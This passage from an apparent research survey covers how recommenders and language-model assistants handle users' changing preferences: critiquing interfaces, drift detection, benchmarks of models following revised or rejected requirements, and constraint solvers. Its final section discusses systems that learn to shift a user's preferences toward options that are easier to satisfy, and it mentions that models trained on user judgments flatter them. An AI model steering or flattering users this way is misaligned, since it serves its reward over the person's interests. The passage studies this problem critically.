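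In their example, a traveller has asked only for a low price. The two cheapest flights cost 200 and 250 and leave from a distant international airport. The most different flight leaves from the city airport, but it costs 900 and arrives at 18:00, so the traveller would dismiss it. A flight from the city airport that costs 400 and arrives at noon is a better suggestion because it would appeal to anyone who cares about the airport or the arrival time.

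Viappiani and colleagues compared strategies on simulated users with hidden preferences. With 200 randomly generated options, random suggestions uncovered 5% of the preferences, options with extreme values 22%, a maximally diverse set 54%, and their own method over 90%. The comparison is biased towards their method, because the simulated users revealed a preference exactly when a suggestion would become the best option, and the method selects suggestions using that same condition. On a catalogue of real student flats the differences were smaller, though their method still did best.

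The study described earlier, in which 40 students each searched twice, provides better evidence. Accuracy rose from 45% to 80% in the group that had suggestions only for the second search, and went from 72% to 67% in the group that had them only for the first, so searching twice doesn't explain the improvement. Suggestions didn't lengthen the search either, as students averaged 4.15 rounds with them and 5.92 without.

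Including suggestions seemed to have almost no drawback in the study, where the screen showed six flats at a time and three of them could be suggestions, but in a comparison of two houses, a suggestion takes up half the question. The study also measured how well suggestions bring out unstated preferences, which is disclosure rather than drift. To look for drift, a system would need to show options that become best if a *known* preference weakens or gains a condition. House B is such an option because it becomes best if the garden pair's weight falls below 6.

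### Inviting criticism

The students searched by *example critiquing*, in which the system shows concrete options and the user says what is wrong with them. They could add, change or remove a preference at any time, so they could report a change without waiting for the system to ask.

Viappiani and colleagues also show why such a system needs a memory. A student wants a cheap, unfurnished flat near the university. A tool without a memory first shows a furnished room for 400 francs. When the student objects to the furniture, it shows an unfurnished flat for 600, 14 minutes away. When the student says this is too far, it shows one for 800, seven minutes away, and when the student objects to the price, it goes back to the flat for 600. It never shows the studio for 600 that is five minutes away, which a tool that remembers the earlier objections would find. But if the student later buys a bicycle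 and stops caring about the distance, the tool that remembers objections will keep applying the old one until the student removes it.

Chen and Pu (2006), in *Evaluating Critiquing-Based Recommender Agents*, found that users made more accurate decisions with less mental effort in a system where they made their own critiques than in one that proposed critiques for them to choose from. Proposed critiques can still shorten a search. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which users who often chose critiques covering several attributes at once needed 6 rounds instead of 22, though these users may have differed from the others in other ways.

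Open criticism also avoids a problem with direct questions about attributes. If a system asks the student whether they prefer a room, a studio or a flat, the student may choose "a flat" only because flats are more often unfurnished. Viappiani and colleagues point out that the system would then rank a worse option above the studio. A badly chosen check could likewise add a preference the user doesn't have.

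### Asking what changed

*Human-in-the-loop Handling of Knowledge Drift* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) presents TRCKD, a system that detects that something has changed and asks the user what it was. TRCKD sorts examples into a hierarchy of concepts. A personal assistant might use it to work out from phone data where its user, Ann, is and who is with her. The hierarchy records, for example, that Dave is one of Ann's bosses. If Ann is promoted above Dave, he belongs under "subordinate" instead. If Dave only moves to another office, the data change but the hierarchy doesn't.

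TRCKD keeps a set of older examples and a set of recent ones for each concept. When the two sets differ by more than a threshold, it highlights the affected concepts on a diagram, and the user corrects the links between them or dismisses the alarm. If the user's reply shows that only the data have changed, TRCKD discards the old examples of that concept. If the reply shows, for example, that an employee named Dave has become a subordinate, it keeps the examples of Dave and also uses them to learn what a subordinate looks like.

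In tests on three datasets, asking the user what had changed worked better than having the program guess, as long as the program detected the change in time. With four changes in sequence, TRCKD's F1 score, which penalises both wrong labels and missed ones, was up to 10 percentage points higher than its competitors' on one dataset and up to 5 points higher on another. It consulted the user only 1.54 times per run on average. Knowing the kind of change helped most when links in the hierarchy changed. When only the data for one concept had changed, discarding old examples did about as well.

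The equivalent question for the house hunter would be whether the garden and the quiet street matter less now or matter only under some new condition. But TRCKD had far more data for deciding when to ask. The changes came after at least 100 labelled examples, and the system kept up to 200 per concept. The researchers also tried a more sensitive detector, which reported three or four times as many changes, and rejected it because so many questions would probably make users lose interest.

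The simulated user always answered correctly. Bontempelli and colleagues assume that people know what has changed, which is plausible in their examples, since Ann knows that she has been promoted or has sold her holiday home. A house hunter who has started working from home would know too. But there is no such event when the garden gradually loses its appeal, or when the weights shift toward whichever house is ahead, as they did in the job-choice experiments. The job-hunting students whom Wells and Iyengar followed thought their preferences were more consistent than they were, so people may sincerely deny a change that their choices show. However, that study covered a year and doesn't show how often people miss a change within one session.

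Asking about circumstances may therefore be better than asking about weights. The house hunter can answer "Has anything changed in your plans?" from memory, and the answer could reveal the new job or the sale of the car.

### When a confirming question is worth asking

Viappiani and colleagues describe earlier work that chooses questions by their *value of information*, which is how much better a decision the answer is likely to lead to. The system should ask if this value exceeds the cost $c$ of the question:

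$$\sum_{y} P(y)\,\max_h \mathbb{E}[f(h) \mid y] \;-\; \max_h \mathbb{E}[f(h)] \;>\; c$$

Here $y$ is a possible answer, $h$ is a house and $f(h)$ is its score. The first term is the expected score of the recommended house if the system asks, and the second is the expected score if it doesn't.

Suppose A and B are the only affordable houses, and the house hunter has unexpectedly chosen B. The earlier calculation then gave a 68% chance that the preferences had not changed, a 14% chance that the garden pair's weight had fallen to 4, and an 18% chance that the pair now counted only with a study. House A is worth 10, 4 or 0 points in these three cases, for an expected value of about 7.3, while B is always worth 6. Without another question, the system should still recommend A.

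If it repeats the comparison and the user picks A, the recommendation stands. If the user picks B again, A's expected score falls to about 4.2 and the system should switch. Averaged over both answers, asking raises the expected score by about 0.7 points. The table compares this with other possibilities:

| Question after the surprising answer | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|
| Repeat the comparison, with independent errors | 0.7 |
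| Repeat it, with a 50% chance that the user copies the last answer | 0 |
| Ask whether preferences have changed, if every reply is correct | 1.4 |
| Ask the same, if half of those who have changed notice it | 0.4 |

The last row also assumes that 10% of people with stable preferences say their preferences have changed. On that assumption, asking directly beats repeating the comparison only if more than about 70% of the people whose preferences have changed notice the change. The second row is a reason to check for change with a different pair of houses that involves the same constraints, so that the user can't just repeat an earlier answer.

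A question has no value if no answer to it would change the recommendation. A single routine check before anything surprising has happened, when the chance of a change in preferences is 10%, has no value because A stays ahead even if the user picks B. A routine check is useful only as part of a plan to ask again after a surprise. The plan takes 1.25 questions on average and gains 0.17 points, so it is worthwhile only if the loss from each question is less than about 0.14 points. If one more question makes 2% of users give up on a house worth 10 points, the average loss is 0.2 points, so the system should ask after a surprise but not run routine checks.

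These results depend on the assumed chance that preferences have changed. If it is 3% before the surprise, as the snack experiment suggested, A stays ahead even after the user chooses B twice, so asking one confirming question would not help. The calculation also assumes that the new preferences will last. In the job-choice experiments, most of the shift had faded after a week, so if the user can wait, asking the confirming question a few days later may be better.

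## How language-model assistants follow revised requirements

A house hunter can tell a chat assistant, "I care less about the garden now that I've seen how much work it is." Because the user has stated the change, the assistant doesn't have to infer it from a run of surprising comparisons. Even so, language models often fail to apply the new requirement in place of the old one.

According to *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), most chat systems keep nothing between turns except the conversation, and they send the whole transcript to the language model again with every new message. This causes part of the difficulty, because the original request for a garden is still in the text when the model writes its next reply, with nothing to mark it as out of date. The model can't rely on the latest message alone, because that message rarely contains the full requirement. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026)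 gives the example of a laptop buyer who writes "Not that one", which makes sense only with the earlier turns.

### Conversations with a checkable ending

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) describes what a user wants as a task plus its arguments. For the house hunter, the task is to find a house, and the arguments include the budget and the garden. During the conversation, the user can *reveal* an argument they had all along, *revise* the value of one they already gave, or *switch* to a related task, such as working out the mortgage, that shares some arguments with the first.

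Revealing, like disclosure, means stating a requirement the person already had. Revising covers only one kind of preference drift, a changed value such as a budget that falls from 300,000 to 280,000 euros, and doesn't cover changes in weight. A new condition would reach the model in the same form as a disclosure, because the person could say "I also need a study" in either case.

The researchers build each conversation backwards from a benchmark problem with a known answer. GPT 5.1 extracts the task and its arguments, then invents wrong values for the user to give first and correct later. If the original problem concerns restaurants in Brooklyn, the user might begin by asking about New York. When the user switches tasks instead, GPT 5.1 invents an earlier, related task. By the last message the requirements always match the original problem, so the benchmark's own checker can score the final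 answer. Automated checks reject wrong values that change more than one detail and earlier tasks that would affect the final answer.

The drawback is that only the last reply counts. The user also introduces each revision with a phrase such as "Wait, I need to correct that", so the model never has to detect an unannounced change.

### Accuracy after six changes

In the main test, each conversation contained two disclosures, two revisions and two switches. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model got the whole problem in one message and when it answered after the six changes.

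| Model | Mathematics | Database queries | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
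| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

Every model lost between 16 and 22 points on the grade-school mathematics problems. The software results vary much more. GPT 5.5 fell only from 86% to 80%, or three tasks out of 50, while three other models fell to zero. The zeros probably have little to do with forgetting requirements, because several models, including GPT 5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on looking through files. The researchers had raised the limit to 200 for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which reached the lower limit more easily.

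All nine models now have successors. Among them, newer models were not consistently better at adapting to changed requirements. GPT 5.5's performance fell more than GPT 5.1's on mathematics and database queries, but less on search and software.

### Revisions cost less than switches

Tack and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately. These are the results for GPT 5.5:

| Changes in the conversation | Mathematics | Database queries | Search | Software |
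|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one message) | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two disclosures | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All six | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

GPT 5.5 scored 2 to 4 points lower with two revisions than without them on three of the tasks, and slightly higher on software. On mathematics, disclosure alone lowered the score by 3 points, revision by 2 and switching to another task by 11.5. These losses total 16.5 points, close to the 18.5 lost when all six changes occur together. Most of the headline drop therefore comes from users switching tasks rather than changing a requirement.

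The results for search don't fit this pattern. Disclosure alone lowered the score most, and adding four more changes raised it from 46% to 57%. One possible reason is that the model could make up to 50 searches per turn, so a longer conversation allowed more searches.

GPT 5.1 was also good at stating what the user currently wanted. When the researchers asked it after each turn of the mathematics conversations, it was right 96% of the time with two revisions and 82% with two switches. But accuracy falls gradually as revisions accumulate, so a long search with many small changes could reduce accuracy more than these figures show.

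GPT 5.1 solved 87.0% of the mathematics problems after four turns that included one change of each kind. Adding three further changes lowered this to 82.0%, but adding three turns that repeated earlier messages instead gave 87.5%, so the length of the conversation doesn't explain the losses.

### Reminders and training

A reminder in each message helps somewhat. Tack and colleagues tested two such reminders with GPT 5.5 on database queries. One told the model to list all current conditions before answering, and the other gave it the correct list. With two switches, the correct list raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached with a single message. The model therefore makes some errors in applying the correct list while the outdated requirements are still in the conversation.

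Letting GPT 5.1 reason for longer made almost no difference to its score on the changing mathematics conversations, which was 82% with extra reasoning and 83% without.

Training on such conversations worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for fewer than 50 steps and rewarded it only for a correct final answer. Its accuracy rose from 64% to 76% on changing conversations and didn't fall on single messages. The training and test problems had the same kind of scripted changes, so these results don't show how well the skill carries over to real users.

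### Changes that the user rejects

People also suggest changes that they don't adopt. A house hunter might write "What if I looked at flats instead?" and then "No, forget that." The original requirement still holds, but the conversation now also contains the rejected one.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, compared accepted and rejected changes on 414 tasks. In one, a chef buys four bags of onions, and the user suggests making it two. The correct cost is $150 if the user then accepts the change and $300 if the user rejects it. A control version has two questions about the number of bags but no proposed change. The eight models in the main test included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Tack and colleagues tested older OpenAI models and none from Anthropic.

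| Version of the task | All eight models | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 91.7% | 93.0% | 95.4% |
| Spread over several messages | 55.4% | 63.0% | 61.1% |
| Spread out, with two clarifying questions | 51.0% | 60.9% | 54.1% |
| Spread out, with an accepted change | 49.9% | 59.7% | 62.1% |
| Spread out, with a rejected change | 47.4% | 53.9% | 58.2% |

(The averages for the two named models are calculated from the paper's results by subject.)

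Accuracy fell more after a rejected change than after an accepted one. An accepted change lowered average accuracy by 5.5 points compared with the plain conversation, but most of that drop also occurred when the user only asked two questions. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy did not fall after an accepted change. A rejected change lowered average accuracy by 8 points, and four rejected proposals in a row lowered it by 21 points in a longer test with four models. A house hunter who considers a change aloud and then rejects it may therefore get less accurate help than one who changes a requirement.

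When a model solved the plain version but failed after a rejected change, the rejected value appeared in 60% of the wrong answers. After accepted changes, only 31% of the new errors contained the old value. The check counts any appearance of the value, even in an explanation, so the old requirement may have caused fewer than 31% of these errors. In one example where a model did use the old value, a woman is paid $2,400, puts half into retirement and spends 20% on her car. The user raises the car payment to 21% and confirms the change, but Claude Sonnet 5 still deducts 20% and reports $720 instead of $696.

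The comparison between versions is more reliable than the absolute scores. Spreading a task over several messages alone lowered performance by 36 points, a far larger drop than disclosure caused for GPT 5.5 in most of Tack and colleagues' tests. Five of the eight models also scored 42% or 43% on the spread-out database tasks, despite large differences in their overall ability, which suggests that something in the conversations or the scoring limited all five. The software tasks are also a weak test of revision, because only a function's name changed.

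Chen and colleagues also trained four smaller open models to follow the current requirement. Each model was given the full conversation and trained to match the word-by-word probabilities of a copy of itself that was given only the current requirements in a single message. Average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 51.1%. It rose from 41.0% to 50.9% after accepted changes and from 31.5% to 38.6% after rejected ones. The method needs a correct statement of the current requirements for every training conversation, which is available for scripted dialogues but not for natural ones.

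### Preferences spread over long histories

Months of conversations with an assistant may not all fit in the model's input. The assistant may instead store notes and retrieve those that seem relevant, so it has to handle notes about preferences the user no longer has.

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that includes PersonaMem-Evo, a test of whether language models keep up with a user's changing preferences. It contains 10 simulated users, each with a history of roughly 600 messages, and 505 multiple-choice questions about what they would now prefer. The users imply their preferences through ordinary requests, such as asking for help with an email. One user likes intense hiking, avoids it after an injury, and later enjoys gentle trail walks. The four answer choices can include one that fits an outdated preference. The researchers removed questions that a model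 could answer from the user's profile alone or without the history.

One study tested eight language models with A-Mem, a memory system that stores linked notes. It then added EvoMem, a log that records a note's contents before and after each revision, the reason for the change and the evidence that prompted it. The system retrieves relevant log entries along with the latest notes.

| Model | A-Mem | With EvoMem |
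|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.5% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.9% | 51.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 50.4% | 47.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 47.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.5% | 44.4% |
| Gemma4-31B | 51.1% | 52.9% |
| Average | 47.3% | 49.0% |

Guessing would give 25%, so these scores leave a lot of room for improvement. EvoMem improved the scores of seven of the eight models, but by less than 2 points on average. Xu and colleagues also grouped the questions into 313 chains of related preferences and counted a chain as correct only if the model answered every question in it correctly. EvoMem raised the average on this measure from 40.0% to 43.2%. The chains contain only 1.6 questions on average, so answering a whole chain is not much harder than answering a single question.

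A more detailed analysis suggests that the gain was small because the stored notes were seldom missing information. On questions about how a preference had changed over time, the notes contained all the necessary evidence 92% of the time without EvoMem and 97% with it. Accuracy on the same questions was only 47% without EvoMem and 52% with it, so the main problem must lie in retrieving the right notes or reasoning from them.

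*STALE* (2026) describes a retrieval failure after a user moved from Seattle to Austin. The memory system had stored both addresses. When asked whether the user still lived in Seattle, the model correctly said no. But when the user asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, the system ranked the old address first among the retrieved notes and the best note about Austin tenth, and the model began its answer with advice about Seattle. A house hunter who has given up the car could get a similarly outdated answer by asking which houses have the best garages, because the request is based on the old preference and a search for similar notes would find it.

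Some notes also depend on others. If the house hunter wanted a garage only for the car, selling the car should make the notes about the car and the garage out of date. *PACMI* (2026) provides 100 test cases in which new evidence undermines a stored note and later conclusions drawn from it. Each case also contains a related note that is still true, so a system can't succeed by deleting everything on the topic.

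The temporary shifts in the job-choice experiments call for a different kind of memory. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, give each user a long-term vector $z^{(L)}$ and a short-term vector $z^{(S)}$, and use their weighted sum to decide which stored preferences to put in front of the model:

$$z = \beta_L z^{(L)} + \beta_S z^{(S)}, \qquad z^{(S)} \leftarrow (1 - \lambda)\, z^{(S)} + \Delta$$

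Here $\Delta$ is an adjustment based on the user's latest reaction, such as "thanks" or "incorrect", and $\lambda$ is the rate at which older reactions lose influence. The short-term vector resets to zero each session, while the long-term vector carries over. A house hunter's enthusiasm one afternoon would have less influence the following week. But the simulated users in the study kept the same preferences throughout, so the experiment didn't test how the system handles drift.

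### Turning the conversation into constraints

In another design, the language model only translates the user's messages into an explicit list of constraints, and a separate program finds the best option. A constraint that the system has deleted from the list can't influence the search, even if the old request is still in the transcript.

*I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) describes MeetMate, a language-model assistant for scheduling meetings. In response to each message, the language model can add, delete or reprioritize a constraint, reply to the user, or trigger a new suggestion. It writes each constraint as a short piece of Python code that tests whether a proposed time satisfies it. MeetMate then scores every possible time, which is feasible because there are few of them. A time's score is the total weight of the constraints it satisfies, as in CLEO's utility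 function.

MeetMate can represent both weight drift and formula revision. If the user says a colleague's attendance is now essential, the model moves that constraint to the top of the list. If the user suggests Thursday and then writes "nevermind", the model can delete the Thursday constraint.

The weights are cruder than CLEO's because each constraint outranks all those below it combined. Suppose the garden and the quiet street are together worth 10 to the house hunter, the metro 6 and a garage 5. A house with the metro and the garage should win by 11 to 10, but a strict order of priorities favors the house with the garden and the quiet street. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) avoids this restriction by having the language model write hard constraints and weighted soft constraints for a solver. The model still needs a number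 for each weight, which a statement like "I care less about the garden" doesn't provide.

*SAILOR* (2026) offers a partial answer. It records every number that the language model had to guess, varies each one over its plausible range, and measures how much the best achievable score changes. It then favours questions about the guesses that change the score most. If the house hunter said that the garden now mattered less, the system could ask one or two comparison questions to find out how far its weight had fallen. The statement would still be needed, because comparisons alone often can't identify which weight changed.

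### Errors in translation

Lawless and colleagues tested the step that translates preferences into functions, using preferences that 64 employees of a technology company had written while scheduling real meetings. With GPT-4, 97% of the generated functions loaded without an error. Among the functions that ran, 96% of the meeting times they accepted were truly acceptable, and they found 94% of all acceptable times. The models were less accurate at deciding whether the system had the information to handle a request, getting this right about 80% of the time.

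Ten people used MeetMate, a scheduling assistant running on GPT-3, to schedule meetings at an imaginary company, and the researchers found 14 errors. Six were faulty code, such as a flipped inequality that turned "after 11am" into "before 11am". In two cases the model's interpretation of a word differed from the user's, for example when it counted any meeting that ended after noon as "in the afternoon". Three times it was wrong about whether it could handle a request, and three times it changed the wrong constraint or carried out only part of a request. Newer models write much better code, but that doesn't tell them what a particular user means by "afternoon".

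A mistake of this kind affects every later suggestion until someone removes it. The participants had trouble finding the cause because they couldn't see the list or the code. When the system flipped the inequality in a request for a meeting within 24 hours, the user thought the system was measuring the 24 hours differently. Another user rewrote the same preference four times. Showing the list would also help with outdated requirements. For example, a house hunter who had sold their car would see "garage" on the list and remember to remove it.

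Translation can also make a vague wish too strict. *TripScore* (2025) describes a traveller who had a meeting all day and wanted to rest on the Thursday. The translator turned this into a requirement to visit attractions named "Meeting" and "Rest", and the solver reported that no plan existed. A search for a minimal correction would then suggest dropping a requirement that the traveller never had.

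Sometimes the language model does part of the solver's job. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) describes models writing their own decisions into the programs they generate. For example, the model might decide that only the northern suburbs have houses with gardens and restrict the search to them. If the house hunter later stops caring about gardens, deleting the garden constraint won't remove that restriction.

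This affects how a system should update its program. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) includes prompts for writing a solver program from scratch and for editing an existing one to meet a new constraint. Editing keeps the parts that still apply, but it would also keep the hidden restriction to the northern suburbs. Starting again would probably remove that restriction, but it could introduce mistakes in constraints that were previously correct.

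A system that uses a solver still has to follow the conversation. MeetMate's language model reads the entire chat before it edits the list of constraints, so it could still add a rejected proposal or miss a revision. *StateWise* (2026) trains a model to write out two lists as it goes, one of active constraints and one of constraints the user has revoked or replaced. Its training dialogues are scripted and have at most three active constraints. *RobustOPT* (2026) turns written descriptions into optimisation programs that the user can edit. In its tests, each later request restated all the changes so far, so the system did not have to keep track of them.

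### Plans revised midway

Travel planning seems a good setting for comparing the two designs, because one revision can affect a whole itinerary. In the problem that *ATLAS* (2025) defines, users can add, remove or modify constraints at any turn, and the final plan must satisfy the constraints in force at the end.

Many tests are narrower than this. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (2025) introduces new constraints over several turns in 120 travel requests, and uses another 134 scenarios to test whether a model puts hard constraints ahead of conflicting soft ones. According to *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), the user in FlexTravelBench adds constraints over two or three turns, and the plan has to satisfy all of them. A late budget limit can force changes throughout the trip, but the model never has to drop an earlier requirement, so this tests how it handles newly disclosed requirements more than how it handles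 changing preferences.

*Trip+* (2026) includes revisions and finds that current models produce feasible plans and meet explicit constraints, but struggle to revise a plan while keeping track of what still applies. Its requests are synthetic and lack the digressions and unclear wording of real conversations.

### Changes that nobody announces

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated users, and most of them announce their changes. In Chen and colleagues' test, the user accepts a proposal with a message such as "Let it change as proposed." PersonaMem-Evo is more realistic because its users only imply their preferences, but a language model wrote their conversations. Announced changes are an easy case, so assistants may well make more errors with real users than on these benchmarks.

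*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) addresses contradictions that users don't point out. Its method extracts stated and implied constraints from a conversation, records the passage that supports each one, and uses the constraints to construct conflicts for a model to detect. A system with such a record could ask the house hunter whether a new request for a small, easy-to-maintain plot replaces the earlier one for a big garden.

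In the MeetMate study, one participant repeatedly said they wanted the first time when everyone was free. At the end of the session, they turned down a late slot because they had started work at seven, and realised that they "subconsciously prioritize" keeping some of their day free. They were probably disclosing a habit they already had. Even so, their stated rule was wrong for that meeting, and they noticed only when they saw a time that satisfied it.

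## Systems that influence the preferences they learn

In most of the examples so far, the house hunter's preferences changed independently of the system, but the system's proposals can also cause the change. Suppose it shows only flats near the metro for a week. The house hunter gets used to the idea of living without a garden, and the weight of "garden AND quiet street" falls from 10 to 4. The system detects the change, discards the old answers, learns the new weights and recommends a metro flat, which the house hunter accepts. Every estimate was accurate, but it is still unclear whether the system served the house hunter well.

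Questions can also have this effect, since comparing two options can shift a person's weights to favour whichever option is ahead. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from research of this kind that eliciting preferences intervenes in how they form. They argue that designers should therefore control how a system influences people's preferences over time, as well as how well it satisfies them.

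The problem gets worse if designers reward a system for the user's later satisfaction. There may be hundreds of affordable flats near the metro and only a few affordable houses with gardens, so a user who has stopped wanting a garden is easier to please. A system trained on that reward can learn to cause that change, even if nobody intended it to.

### Preferences that respond to the system's actions

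Researchers usually describe decisions made in steps as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system observes a state and takes an action, which leads to a new state and earns a reward. The rule for calculating the reward never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change by defining a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*:

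$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\} \rangle, \qquad T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

$S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. The new element, $\theta$, is whatever in the person's mind affects how they judge outcomes, including preferences, beliefs and moods. $\Theta$ is the set of values $\theta$ can take, and each value has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition rule $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state and the next $\theta$, and both can depend on the system's action $a_t$. For the house hunter, $s$ could be the homes seen so far, $a$ the next home to show, and $\theta$ the current weights.

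Under the paper's definition, a system *influences* the person if $\theta$ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no single way of acting is best according to every $\theta$ the person could reach. The housing example is normatively ambiguous because the old weights favour the garden house and the new ones favour the metro flat.

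### Two proposals, three scores

Suppose the system shows one home at each of two steps. It can show a garden house with no metro nearby or a metro flat with no garden or quiet street. The user's disappointment with a home is the total weight of the features it lacks, and the system's score is the negative of that total. Immediately after the system shows the metro flat, the combined weight of the garden and quiet street falls from 10 to 4 and stays there.

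| Homes shown | Initial preferences | Preferences at each step | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden house twice | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| Metro flat, then garden house | −16 | −16 | −10 |
| Metro flat twice | −20 | −14 | −8 |

The initial preferences rank the three sequences in the order shown, and the final preferences reverse it. Scoring each step by the preferences held at the time still puts the garden house first, but moves "metro flat twice" up to second.

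A longer search changes the result for the current preferences. Showing the garden house loses 6 points at every step, while showing the metro flat loses 10 at the first step and 4 at each later one. The totals are equal after three steps, and in any longer search the system does better by showing metro flats. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who can move irreversibly from one $\theta$ to another. If the long-run average reward is higher after the move than it could be without it, influencing the person is optimal over a long enough period.

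The definition of the score can also determine whether a system benefits from changing the user, even if it makes no difference for a user whose weights are stable. The utility function in earlier sections adds the weights of the requirements a home meets, while the score in this example subtracts the weights of those it doesn't. When the weights are fixed at 10 and 6, the two scores always differ by 16, so they pick the same home. When the weights can move, showing the garden house twice scores 20 under the utility function by all three standards, and showing the metro flat twice scores only 12, so the system gains nothing from the shift.

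### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could choose, and find a fault in each:

| Objective | What it maximises | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Reward at each step by the preferences held then | Often rewards influence, especially over long periods |
| Final reward | Reward for the whole sequence by the last preferences | Ignores earlier objections, so it permits even more influence |
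| Initial reward | Reward for the whole sequence by the first preferences | Can lock people into old preferences or make them unhappy later |
| Natural-shifts reward | Reward by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, provided preferences develop as they would without the system | May leave the system able to do little or nothing |
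| Myopic reward | Reward for the next step only | Can still reward influence, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Reward by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose them |
| ParetoUD | Improvements over inaction that no reachable $\theta$ objects to | Often permits only inaction |

The faults appear in small invented examples. In one, a user called Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one he sees at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. Leaving Bob alone earns 10 per step. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns a real-time reward of 100 (−100 + 100 + 100), while leaving him alone earns 30.

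The initial reward avoids this problem but fails Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that maximises it would push Derek into poetry and keep him there, even though he would hate it once he became a poet. Looking only one step ahead fails in a third example, where clickbait gets a click now but makes users distrust later recommendations. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason.

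Existing systems use approximate versions of these objectives. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period come close to optimising real-time reward. Training a language model on people's judgments of finished responses resembles optimising final reward, which could help explain why such models flatter users. CLEO uses its current weights to choose each pair of houses, without planning ahead, so it is closest to the myopic objective. Its objective does not reward preparing the user for later proposals, but its choices can still narrow what the user sees.

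The mathematics can't determine which objective is right. In a second example from Carroll and colleagues, with the same numbers as Bob's, Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but after exercising she is glad it did. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule that uses only the states, actions and rewards has to treat them the same way.

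### Which preferences deserve service

The case for using the initial preferences is that the house hunter held them before the system could affect them. The philosopher Derek Parfit's "present-aim theory" similarly bases rational action on a person's present aims and gives no special weight to future ones. The main objection is that people learn. Someone who discovers how much work a garden takes has good reason to care less about having one, and a system that held them to their first answers would ignore what they had learned.

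The latest preferences belong to the person who will live in the home, and that person may know more than they did at the start. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) discusses Thaler and Sunstein's test for *nudges*, which steer people's choices by changing how the options are presented. A nudge passes if the person, thinking clearly and fully informed, would later judge themselves better off.

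Paul and Sunstein objected that a nudge can create the approval that justifies it. In Pettigrew's example, a government nudges someone who would rather stay childless into adopting. The person comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, but only because it changed what they value. The week of metro flats could produce the same kind of approval.

Pettigrew gives a case where requiring approval both before and after does not fix this. Someone values becoming a parent at 128 and staying childless at 120. If they adopt, these values fall to 12 for parenthood and 8 for childlessness. They prefer parenthood at both times, but adopting leaves them with a life they value at 12 when they could have had one they valued at 120.

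Pettigrew therefore proposes that people judge each option by a weighted average of how their earlier and later selves would value it. If the earlier self gets three quarters of the weight, parenthood is worth $0.75 \times 128 + 0.25 \times 12 = 99$, which is less than 120. On the disappointment scale, the metro flat averages $0.75 \times (-10) + 0.25 \times (-4) = -8.5$, and the garden house stays at −6. The metro flat would score higher only if the later self had more than two thirds of the weight.

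This counts the values of both selves, but the system has to know the weights. Pettigrew suggests inferring them from what people say and how they have chosen before, though he acknowledges that many people have never settled them. The average also requires both selves to use the same scale, which pairwise comparisons can't establish. And a nudge can still pass if it changes the person's values enough. In the adoption case, the person values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12 beforehand, but parenthood at 128 afterwards. With the same weights, parenthood averages 38, so the nudge passes. People can limit this effect by giving little weight to a future self they don't recognise as themselves.

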